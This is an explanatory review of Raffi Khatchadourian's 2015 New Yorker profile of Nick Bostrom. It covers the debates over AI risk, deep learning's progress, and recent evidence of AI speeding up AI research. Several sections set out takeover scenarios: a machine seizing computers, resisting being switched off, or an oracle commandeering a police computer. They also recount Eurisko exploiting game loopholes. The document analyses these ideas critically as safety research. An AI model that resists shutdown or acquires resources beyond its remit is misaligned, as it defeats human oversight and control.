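# "The Doomsday Invention": The New Yorker's 2015 Article on Nick Bostrom and the Danger of AI

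## The article and the dispute it reported

*The Doomsday Invention* (2015), by Raffi Khatchadourian, is a magazine article about the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the dispute over his claim that artificial intelligence could end humanity. The New Yorker ran it in its November 23, 2015, issue under "A Reporter at Large", its heading for long reported pieces, with the subtitle "Will artificial intelligence bring us utopia or destruction?" The article was online by November 17, when Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, recommended it to followers of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

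Khatchadourian, a staff writer at the magazine since 2008, wrote more than ten thousand words in three parts. "Omens" describes Bostrom's life and his thinking about extinction. "The Machines" covers the history of AI research and the argument of Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. "Mission Control" starts in Bostrom's offices in Oxford and moves to a hall full of AI engineers in London.

Bostrom's best-selling book *Superintelligence* prompted the article. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought it important. Oddly, the people who saw no problem with AI, Khatchadourian observes, "tend to work in artificial intelligence".

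### How Khatchadourian reported it

Much of the article's first-hand material comes from the Future of Humanity Institute, the research group Bostrom directed at Oxford. Khatchadourian spent time there in 2015, watched Bostrom blend his liquid lunch, and sat in on a staff discussion, which Bostrom was at first reluctant to allow. The half-dozen people there were trying to work out whether a disaster such as a continent-wide famine could set off political events that ended in extinction. He also interviewed about ten computer scientists. On Khatchadourian's last day in Oxford, Bostrom was hurrying to catch a train to London to speak at the Royal Society, where the article's closing scenes take place.

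Khatchadourian gives neither the date nor the title of that event. The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2015) page identifies it as a one-day conference on machine learning, held on May 22, 2015, with more than 150 delegates. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave the keynote, and Bostrom sat on a panel about long-term social and economic effects. Other sources support the article's quotations. In the article, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, describes its mission as solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else". The Royal Society's *Machine learning Conference report*, published a month after the article, lists the same two steps in nearly the same words. Bostrom's line about AI as a portal humanity must pass through also appears, with a word or two different, in *The Royal Society*, a report in the trade publication Computing.

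Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom avoided talking about existential risk on stage, but the Royal Society's page lists it among the things Bostrom described. Perhaps whoever wrote the page supplied the term. This small discrepancy is the only one of any substance in Khatchadourian's account of the day's talks.

### Bostrom and his vocabulary

Bostrom grew up as Niklas Boström in Helsingborg, in southern Sweden, and was forty-two when the article appeared. As a graduate student in London in 1996, he joined an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute in California. Its members were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and they wanted superintelligent machines built for that purpose. Bostrom soon co-founded a more academic body, the World Transhumanist Association, and wrote a doctoral thesis centred on the Doomsday Argument,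 an attempt to infer from probability theory how long civilisation will last. In 2015 he still had ties to the movement and badly wanted AI to succeed, even as he warned about it. At the Royal Society, Khatchadourian noticed a band around his ankle with contact details for Alcor, a company that would freeze his body within hours of his death.

In 2002 Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. In 2005 he founded the institute at Oxford with money from James Martin, a futurist and technology millionaire. Musk gave the institute $1.5 million shortly after the London trip. It closed in 2024, and Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded.

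*Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a different book. Around 2009 Bostrom was writing a survey of existential risks that included chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. The AI chapter kept growing while the other dangers came to seem less pressing, and he eventually moved it into its own file.

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. The stage before it is human-level AI, a machine that can do intellectual work about as well as a person. Khatchadourian and the people he quotes often call this "A.I.", which can confuse a reader today. A researcher in the article who puts A.I. decades away is talking about human-level machines, not existing systems such as speech recognition. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, proposed that a machine able to design better machines would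 start an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-feeding rise in intelligence. The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligent machine does what people want. Bostrom also distinguishes a system's final goal, which it ultimately aims at, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help it reach the final goal. A machine whose final goal is to win a game might acquire more computers as an instrumental goal.

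### Scientists and transhumanists

Khatchadourian traces the dispute to AI researchers' retreat from their original goal. The 1955 proposal that launched the field promised machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Early programs worked in the laboratory but failed outside it. After the first of several "A.I. winters", researchers turned to separate abilities, such as vision or speech, and few still asked what would happen if the original project succeeded.

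Outsiders took up the question. According to the article, Bostrom founded his institute in 2005, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, a best-seller that predicted a merger of people and machines, the same year. The article also dates the start of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence's operations in Silicon Valley to 2005. Khatchadourian never names the institute's "primary founder", Eliezer Yudkowsky, but describes him as a former member of the Extropian group who published a stream of writing on the dangers of AI.

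"The two communities could not have been more different", Khatchadourian writes, and he illustrates the difference with two meetings, both of which left documents. The first, in California in 2009, ended in scepticism. The second, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, led to an open letter that many leading researchers signed.

### Asilomar, 2009

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist, commissioned the earlier meeting as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body. AAAI's page on the panel lists 25 members in three groups and dates their meeting at the Asilomar conference grounds to February 21–22, 2009. Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering, and Khatchadourian says Horvitz picked the place for its symbolic value. But in the co-chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel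 on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) say they chose it mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They acknowledge the symbolism but say the two cases had little in common, since the biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium on research, while AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

Khatchadourian reports the panel's conclusions accurately. Horvitz and Selman describe "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. Some panelists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one would be. The group that dealt with these fears also proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely.

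Khatchadourian writes that some panelists feared the gathering was based on "a perception of urgency" generated largely by the transhumanists. The chairs wrote only that some panelists thought the study took place amid such a perception among "non-experts", and gave as an example a book and a forthcoming film called *The Singularity is Near*. The book is Kurzweil's, so attributing the perception to transhumanists is fair enough, but it makes the division between the two camps seem slightly sharper than it does in the panel's written account.

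The panel's members also disagreed with one another. David McAllester, who chaired the group on control, told Khatchadourian that claiming 99 per cent certainty of fifty safe years "feels like hubris to me". According to *The Singularity* (2009), a computer scientist's post on the blog Computational Complexity, McAllester had gone further that year, saying that machines would certainly out-think people one day and might do so within a couple of decades. The post was a response to *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), a front-page New York Times report on the meeting, whose headline was nearly the opposite of what the panel had concluded. The blogger compared the report to bad science fiction.

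Khatchadourian leaves out what followed the Asilomar panel. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Stanford University programme that grew directly from it, with a new assessment of AI's effects every five years for a century. He lists loss of control among the topics and comments that "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." The profession therefore had a long-term programme that covered the question before the Puerto Rico meeting, though it was only one of about eighteen topics.

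### Deep learning

Deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, arrived between the two meetings. These networks consist of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The bottom layer receives a photograph as raw pixels. Each layer above responds to combinations of active units in the layer below, so the network combines pixels into elements of the image, and those elements into features that the top layer uses to name the object. In training, the computer compares the network's answer with the correct one, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. The core ideas dated from the 1980s, but researchers lacked enough computing power and labelled examples until about 2010, when cheap video-game processors and the mass of data online provided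 them.

Khatchadourian's main yardstick is ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs. In the annual contest built on it, programs sorted pictures into a thousand categories, and a program made an error if the right label was not among its five best guesses. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep network from Hinton's group won, and to 6.7% in 2014.

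The article gives an error rate of 4.8% for Google's network and five per cent for humans. The Google figure is right, though Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, reported it for a group of networks working together. The human figure is much less reliable. An account of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), reported error rates of 5.1% for one trained annotator and about 12% for a second, so the figure for humans describes one person who had practised. A Microsoft team also beat the 5.1% mark, but warned in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) that its result did not show machines to be better than people at recognising objects in general. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked the standard set of validation images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A lead of 0.3 percentage points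 over one annotator therefore means very little, but doubts about the human baseline do not affect the fall in machine error from 28% to under 5% in five years.

The other example is DeepMind's game-playing program. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave a network the last four screen images from a 1980s video game and had it estimate the total score that would follow each possible move. The program usually made the move with the highest estimate, sometimes tried one at random, and used the points it won to correct its estimates. The researchers did not give it the rules. Using the same design for all seven games, it beat every earlier method on six and a human expert on three.

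Khatchadourian reports these numbers correctly, then adds a boxing game in which the program pinned its opponent down and pummelled him. Boxing was not among the seven games, so the example presumably comes from DeepMind's 2015 follow-up, which covered 49.

He also records Hassabis's admission that the system failed hopelessly at tasks requiring long-range planning or patience for a delayed reward. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists *Montezuma's Revenge* as one of the games that caused this trouble, since long stretches of play earn no points. That limit lasted about five years, until *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented a DeepMind program that beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual test set.

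### Puerto Rico, 2015

The physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute hosted the second meeting. The institute's page, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), dates the meeting to January 2–5, 2015, and notes that no media were present and that nobody could share a participant's statements without permission. Khatchadourian therefore had to rely on what people told him later, such as Tegmark's joke that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights.

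The programme was broader than the article suggests. Law, economics and the prospects for human-level AI had their own sessions. The intelligence explosion took up one afternoon, with talks by Bostrom, Musk, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Bart Selman, the Cornell professor who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel. Yudkowsky was on the discussion panel that followed.

Selman's slides are the best evidence for the change of mood, because he had helped to run both meetings. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he told the Puerto Rico audience that the general feeling in 2009 had been that AI needed careful study but "no high urgency". Five years on, he saw a change "among a good fraction of AI researchers". His main explanation was that machines had at last begun to see and hear, so decades of work on planning and reasoning, which had taken such input for granted, could now be put to use. He also pointed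 out that the field had not predicted the success of deep learning, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. But he found no consensus on how to respond. Horvitz and Selman helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and at least five of the nineteen people in AAAI's photograph from Asilomar appear again in the one from Puerto Rico. Most of the other guests were new, and many already worked on AI risk. Comparing the meetings therefore gives some indication of what respectable researchers were now willing to discuss, but not of how far opinion in the field as a whole had moved.

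The open letter followed within days. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, dates it to January 11 and reports more than seventy initial signatories; thousands more signed later. Khatchadourian correctly describes it as a call for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter is mild. Its text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) page reproduces, mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, and its firmest demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Hinton, Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed it, as did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who in the article dismisses fear of intelligent machines as a "Frankenstein complex".

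The letter is consistent with the Asilomar report, which had also called for research on verifying how complex systems behave, and it cites the Asilomar panel as a forerunner. The researchers who signed in 2015 agreed that AI safety was a proper subject for their field, without agreeing that Bostrom was right.

### Who speaks in the article

Apart from Bostrom, the article features mostly his friends and colleagues, who explain him, and computer scientists, who judge his ideas. The friends and colleagues are Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord from Oxford, and Daniel Hill, a philosopher who knew Bostrom as a student. Among the computer scientists, Horvitz, Selman, McAllester, Etzioni and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon had all served on the Asilomar panel, though Khatchadourian does not mention this about Etzioni or Mitchell. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, is Bostrom's strongest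 ally in this group. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford and Tomaso Poggio of M.I.T. are doubtful, and Jaron Lanier of Microsoft thinks the whole debate is really about religion. Hinton talks to Bostrom, and then briefly to Khatchadourian, as the London conference breaks up, while Hassabis speaks only from the stage.

Yudkowsky's absence is the most conspicuous, since he wrote so much of the early work on AI risk. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading figures in deep learning who signed the letter, do not appear either. Khatchadourian quotes no women and no philosopher who disagrees with Bostrom. The objections in the piece come from people who build AI systems, and they are mostly about how soon such machines might arrive.

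## Bostrom's argument as the article presents it

Khatchadourian never sets out Bostrom's argument in one place. He spreads it through the profile, the history of AI research and the discussion of *Superintelligence*, and mixes it with Bostrom's ideas about space and the far future. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Machines can surpass people. If the brain is a biological machine, engineers could in principle match it and then go further.
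2. The rise may be sudden, either through an intelligence explosion or because the last step from "village idiot" to genius turns out to be small.
3. A machine with a harmless final goal may still be dangerous, because resources, and protection against being turned off, would help it reach almost any goal.
4. A machine that only answers questions may not be any safer.
5. People should therefore solve the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligent machine.

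Much of this argument is old. Khatchadourian quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control eventually, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. Khatchadourian sees Bostrom's contribution as applying the methods of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of existing ideas. Bostrom warns in the book that many of its points are probably wrong, and adds in an endnote that he doesn't know which ones.

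Hardly anyone in the article disputes the first step. Even Etzioni thinks most computer scientists would agree that such machines could exist in a million years. People disagree mostly about when the machines could arrive and about the steps that follow.

### A sudden rise

The article quotes I. J. Good as saying that "An ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", but omits the first half of his sentence. Toby Ord, an Oxford colleague of Bostrom's who appears in the article, quotes the passage more fully in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good first defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, then pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities. The first round of improvement therefore follows from his definition, though the article's shortened quotation makes it read as a prediction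 given without an argument.

But an intelligence explosion needs many rounds of self-improvement, and the gains must not shrink too quickly from one round to the next. Good called the explosion unquestionable without showing that the gains would meet this condition. Khatchadourian reports that the Asilomar panel was sceptical because nobody knew whether machine intelligence had an upper limit, whether better software could replace slow learning from experience, or whether a program could rewrite itself without crippling itself.

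Bostrom also describes how machine intelligence could rise suddenly without self-improvement. He imagines researchers working for decades to bring a machine to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot. He told Khatchadourian that the brains of a village idiot and a genius are almost identical, so the step from one to the other might be trivial, and nobody would have been alarmed before it happened.

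This argument is weaker than Good's. The similarity between two brains is only indirect evidence of how much engineering separates two machines. AI also hasn't advanced through the levels of animal intelligence in order. DeepMind's early game-playing programs beat human experts at some Atari games and did very badly at others, a mix of abilities that matches neither an animal nor a "village idiot". Bostrom may still be right that progress can look unthreatening until late, but the argument for this would have to rest on how AI systems develop.

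### Eurisko's fleet

Khatchadourian begins the third step with a real program, Eurisko, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In 1981 Eurisko taught itself to play a naval role-playing game. After ten thousand practice matches, it settled on a fleet of thousands of small ships that could not move, most of them intended as cannon fodder, and decisively beat its human opponents in a national tournament. The players insisted on changing the rules, but Eurisko won again the following year by sinking its own damaged ships.

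The example shows only that a program with a harmless goal found a strategy that people thought grotesque, because neither the rules nor its goal ruled it out, and that it found another loophole when the organisers closed the first. Eurisko acquired nothing outside the game, had no way to stop anyone switching it off, and sacrificed only simulated sailors. It also didn't win alone, since Lenat worked closely with the program and gave himself more than half the credit.

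Khatchadourian connects Eurisko to the danger by asking what would happen if such a program were superintelligent and connected to the internet. It might acquire computers and invent new technology to help it win. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't win if it were off. It could have these instrumental goals without malice or fear of death, and might simply give "as much heed to human life as humans do to ants".

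Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that even a machine with a modest goal, such as winning one game by Friday, may keep spending resources to make sure it has succeeded, because it can never be completely certain. This is his answer to the objection that such a machine would have little use for a continent's worth of computers. The argument applies to a machine that values any increase in certainty, however small. It is much weaker for one built to stop when success is likely enough, although specifying "enough" safely is itself part of the control problem.

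Others object to the idea that machines would be, in the article's words, "rigidly fixated on their ultimate goals". They argue that anything clever enough to outwit humanity would notice that its goal was pointless. Bostrom answers in his book with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine would judge a proposed change of goal by the goal it already had. If its only goal was to win, it would reject a new goal because it would expect to win less after the change.

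This explains why a machine with a clear final goal would tend to keep it, but not why a machine would have one in the first place. Lenat gave Eurisko its goal explicitly. Developers of modern language models shape their behaviour through training, and cannot inspect a model to find its ultimate aim. Such a model might have several conflicting aims, or aims that change from one situation to the next. Bostrom's machine with a fixed goal is therefore only one possibility. The others are not obviously safer, since nobody can predict what a very capable system with unstable aims would do.

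### The oracle

One possible safeguard is to build a machine that only answers questions, which Bostrom calls an oracle. He told Khatchadourian that this might not help: "There might be agent-like processes within it." To answer a hard question, a machine may have to make plans, run tests and pursue smaller goals, which is the same kind of activity that makes an independent agent risky.

The article illustrates the danger of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, with a joke about *Back to the Future*. Someone asks whether a DeLorean can be converted into a time machine, and the device, while testing hypotheses, uses a police computer to impound one. The example is slightly unfair, because a machine that can operate a police computer is no longer limited to answering yes or no. If engineers cut it off from other machines, the remaining danger lies in its answers and in what people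 do with them. In his book, Bostrom is more favorable to oracles than the article suggests. He regards them as comparatively easy to confine, and worries about the power they would give their owners.

Developers have built agents anyway. The *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published in November 2026 describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. Bostrom had expected something like this in the 1990s, when he argued in his first paper on superintelligence that, even without any guarantee of safety, superintelligent machines would "probably be created nevertheless", because businesses and governments would find them irresistible.

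### Control first

*Superintelligence* opens with a fable in which sparrows look for an owl's egg, hoping to raise an owl that will protect them. Finding an egg seems so hard that they put off studying how to tame an owl. Bostrom fears that people are making the same mistake, since he thinks learning to control AI may take longer than building it. At the Royal Society he complained that people thought the problem was either hopeless or so easy that it would solve itself, and that both views excused them from making any effort now.

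The fable assumes that the sparrows could learn something useful before they had an owl. Etzioni doubted this, because he had once explored such questions and concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. In 2015 that was a reasonable worry, since a control method designed for the wrong kind of machine might be useless. But it is an objection to particular research projects, and gives no reason to expect that people will quickly find a way to control the right kind of machine once it exists.

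### A billionth of a billionth of one per cent

Bostrom also argues that preventing extinction should take priority even when the risk is small. As Khatchadourian reports it, Bostrom imagines trillions of digital minds thriving across the cosmos and gives this future a 1% chance. He reasons that even lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would then do a hundred billion times as much good as saving a billion people alive today.

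The arithmetic is wrong. A billionth of a billionth of one per cent is 10⁻²⁰, so the expected number of lives saved is the future population multiplied by 10⁻² and by 10⁻²⁰. For a trillion (10¹²) minds, this gives 10⁻¹⁰, or one ten-billionth of a life, whereas the stated result is a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰ lives.

| Future lives assumed | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 10¹² (the article's "trillions") | 10⁻¹⁰ |
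| 10⁴² (needed for the stated result) | 10²⁰ |
| 10⁵² (Bostrom's own figure) | 10³⁰ |

Bostrom's figure comes from his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which estimates that a technologically mature civilisation could produce at least 10⁵² lives. He made an arithmetic error that understated his result by a factor of ten billion. In *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a thread on an online forum for effective altruists, one reader got 10³⁰ where Bostrom had 10²⁰, and another confirmed the correction. Khatchadourian copied Bostrom's result but replaced the 10⁵² lives with "trillions", which leaves the article's version too small by a factor of 10³⁰.

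Correcting the numbers makes the underlying problem plainer, because with 10⁵² lives at stake, almost any imaginable reduction in risk outweighs everything else a person could do. Bostrom knows how strange such reasoning can get, and the article briefly mentions a dialogue he wrote about it. In the dialogue, an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to return with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until the expected value favours paying. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the rule of maximising expected value, though philosophers disagree about how to fix it.

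The argument is also hard to apply, because nobody can measure a change of 10⁻²⁰ in the probability of extinction, or even tell whether a particular action raises or lowers it. A book warning about superintelligence might make engineers more careful, or it might persuade investors that superintelligence is worth building.

Bostrom's calculation also depends on the risk of extinction falling to almost nothing once humanity survives the present danger. If every century instead carried the same one-in-six risk, humanity could expect to survive five more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to six, a gain of one century's lives, which is large but far below 10⁵².

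Concern about AI doesn't depend on counting digital minds. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But this argument requires evidence that the chance is about 1%, and multiplying by a larger population doesn't provide it.

### The far future and the silent sky

One of the two more general ideas behind Bostrom's argument is the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom compares this to a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to predict, but who will certainly have arrived after five. If the conjecture is true and superintelligence is possible, people will eventually build it unless they stop the work. That strengthens the first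 step of the argument, but it gives no date and no reason to expect harm.

The argument for a "Great Filter", a term coined by the economist Robin Hanson, starts from the absence of visible aliens. The article puts the number of Earth-like planets in the galaxy at ten billion, many of them far older than Earth, and Bostrom estimates that probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light could colonise the Milky Way in twenty million years. Since nobody seems to have done so, some stage between dead matter and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. Bostrom hopes that this stage is behind us, perhaps in the origin of life, so he would welcome a lifeless Mars: "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirits." If life starts easily, the filter is more likely to lie ahead, perhaps in a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that destroys almost all of them.

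This gives some reason to take unknown technologies seriously, but it is poor evidence that AI in particular is the danger. By Bostrom's own reasoning, a superintelligence that destroyed its makers would go on gathering resources. It should spread through the galaxy and be as visible as the civilisation it replaced, but we see no sign of either.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Stuart Russell argues for caution by telling AI researchers a story from physics to show that breakthroughs "can happen overnight". In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had helped show how much energy atoms contain, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming them was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk, irritated, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford threw him out when he came to explain it, but a decade later the idea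 was part of the atomic bomb.

Szilard did have the idea overnight, but finding a way to use it took longer. He did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and physicists discovered the fission of uranium only at the end of 1938. Still, five years is a short time for something a leading expert had called impossible to become a military project, and the story is a good answer to anyone who dismisses human-level AI only because experts do.

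Rutherford's mistake cannot show that the sceptics of 2015 were wrong. People remember him because he was mistaken, and forget the experts who correctly dismissed an idea. AI has its own history of failed optimism, beginning with the 1955 proposal's hope for a significant advance in one summer. Khatchadourian acknowledges this, calling the history of science "an uneven guide".

The article also recounts that in 1942 Robert Oppenheimer worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that a later study found the scenario unreasonable for the weapons then in development. The physicists had a theory that let them check the fear. Russell correctly told Khatchadourian that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that Bostrom's problems were not real, but there was also no theory that could prove they were.

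### Code that improves itself

Khatchadourian wrote in 2015 that no programmer had created "code that can substantially improve itself". That is no longer true. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 2026), a Chinese-language survey, describes several systems that modify the tools, memory and instructions around an AI model and keep the changes for later rounds. Without altering the underlying model, AIDE² found seven improvements while running by itself for eight days, and ELITE raised its score on a software-engineering test from 60.0% to 85.6%.

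Changing the model itself has proved harder. In one experiment that 虎嗅网 reports, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights, improved for eight successive rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse, which supports the old worry about programs that cripple themselves.

The larger change is in how companies develop AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and Fortune (2026) reported that Claude, the company's own AI, wrote more than 80% of the code. More code does not necessarily mean proportionately more progress, and The Decoder called the real productivity gain unclear.

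Better evidence came in November. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

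AISI notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and Anthropic wrote of fully autonomous self-improvement, "We are not there yet". But this is a partial form of the feedback that Good described, and it is already affecting the speed of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

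### Ord's doubts about an explosion

Ord examines whether it will compound. In many models of an intelligence explosion, a system's capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to Aʳ. Growth is exponential if r is 1, but if r is even slightly above 1, capability approaches infinity within a finite time.

Ord objects that improvement comes in rounds. Developers design a system, train it, and then use it to build the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time, a term borrowed from the physics of nuclear chain reactions. If rounds can never be shorter than some minimum, only a limited number will fit into a year, and each adds a limited amount. Capability then cannot reach infinity by any date, however large the gains per round. It could do so only if the length of the rounds quickly shrank towards zero.

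A model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how this could work. Suppose AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years and each one after that takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into four years. In reality, some rounds are hard to shorten. A program can revise its own tools in seconds, but better training methods take months to produce results, and a new way of making chips can take decades.

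*Three types of intelligence explosion* partly answers worries about limits. It describes three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. If better software alone cannot sustain an explosion, better chips might, followed by more factories. But the later loops are slower, so an explosion that relied on them would lose some of the suddenness that Bostrom's second step needs.

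Ord does not expect infinities. He thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as machines took over the research, settle at a new and much faster rate, and eventually level off, perhaps well below any theoretical limit on intelligence. This does not reassure him, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, leaving little time for safety research or for society to respond. His mathematics counts much more against Good's idea of an endless rise in intelligence than against Bostrom's fear of being caught unprepared.

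In Ord's models, growth can accelerate before either an explosion or a plateau, so a measurement over a few months, such as METR's figure, can't establish which is under way. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

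## What AI researchers told the magazine, and how their forecasts have fared

The sceptics in the article mostly argued that human-level AI was too far off to worry about. Edward Feigenbaum told Khatchadourian that it was "eons away" and that discussing it so early was ridiculous. Oren Etzioni said no responsible person would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. He said he might be wrong, but he wanted to see evidence.

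Khatchadourian attributes the most famous version of this view only to "another leading researcher", who worried about intelligent machines no more than about overpopulation on Mars. The researcher was Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from early 2015, Ng said that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. This claim is narrower than the article's version because it concerns how to spend research time. Ng thought the problem might arise in hundreds or thousands of years and could see nothing productive to do about it yet. His technical argument was that translation programs had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated badly, so people must learn in some very different way. By December, he was using overpopulation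 on Alpha Centauri as the comparison instead, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015).

Jaron Lanier objected that the debate was "really about religion", telling Khatchadourian that people were imagining an end of days to cope with the human condition. The article offers some support for this. Bostrom has paid to have his body frozen, and in the closing scene he compares a merger of digital minds to religious ideas of heaven. But a belief can have religious motives and still be true, and Lanier's explanation fits Russell and McAllester poorly, since neither came to the subject through transhumanism. Lanier made no forecast, so developments in AI since 2015 can't confirm or refute his remark.

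Other researchers thought Bostrom's ideas distracted people from present problems such as privacy, unemployment, weapons and unsafe driverless cars. Ng similarly told Splinter that he worried more about jobs. Bostrom feared that interest in these nearer problems would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term". Both sides assumed that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another, and researchers have since tested that assumption in experiments.

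### Researchers who were less sure

David McAllester, who refused to promise fifty years of safety from AI, also thought intelligent machines would inevitably design smarter versions of themselves, according to a newspaper report quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*.

Tom Mitchell told Khatchadourian that how far away AI was depended on how intelligence works. If the brain is a collection of a million separate tricks that evolution found, such as one for smell and another for faces, then AI was very far away. If intelligence comes from about twenty-three general mechanisms working together, it might be much closer. Computer vision had improved without a million tricks, and Mitchell no longer felt, as he had twenty-five years earlier, that there were "gaping holes", though the field lacked a good way to put the parts together. Progress since then favours his second possibility.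 Developers now train one general kind of network on text, images and code, and the same model can translate, write software and prove theorems.

Stuart Russell was worried, and impressed by how quickly the field was advancing. He cited a video of a four-legged robot that kept its balance when someone kicked it, and concluded, "Locomotion: done." This was premature, as Khatchadourian notes elsewhere in the article that AI could barely guide robots to open doors.

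Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward, was the only researcher to give a spread of probabilities. The article reports that he saw a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 10% chance that it never comes. In slides that the Future of Life Institute published, he also gave a 50% chance by 2040 and advised researchers to consider the possibility in their career plans. These numbers leave a 40% chance that human-level AI arrives after 2040.

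### Poggio's twenty years

In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio said in an interview that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine. He said it would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. On November 17, Google announced a program that described the content of images.

*A picture is worth a thousand (coherent) words* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) explains how the program worked. A network that recognises objects normally ends in a layer that picks a label. The researchers removed that layer and fed the network's internal description of the picture into a second network, which turned it into a sentence, much as a translation program turns French into German. They trained both networks together on captioned photographs. The program produced "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top oven"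 for a photograph it had never seen. The researchers claimed only to have come "a bit closer" to what people can do, and showed captions of varying accuracy.

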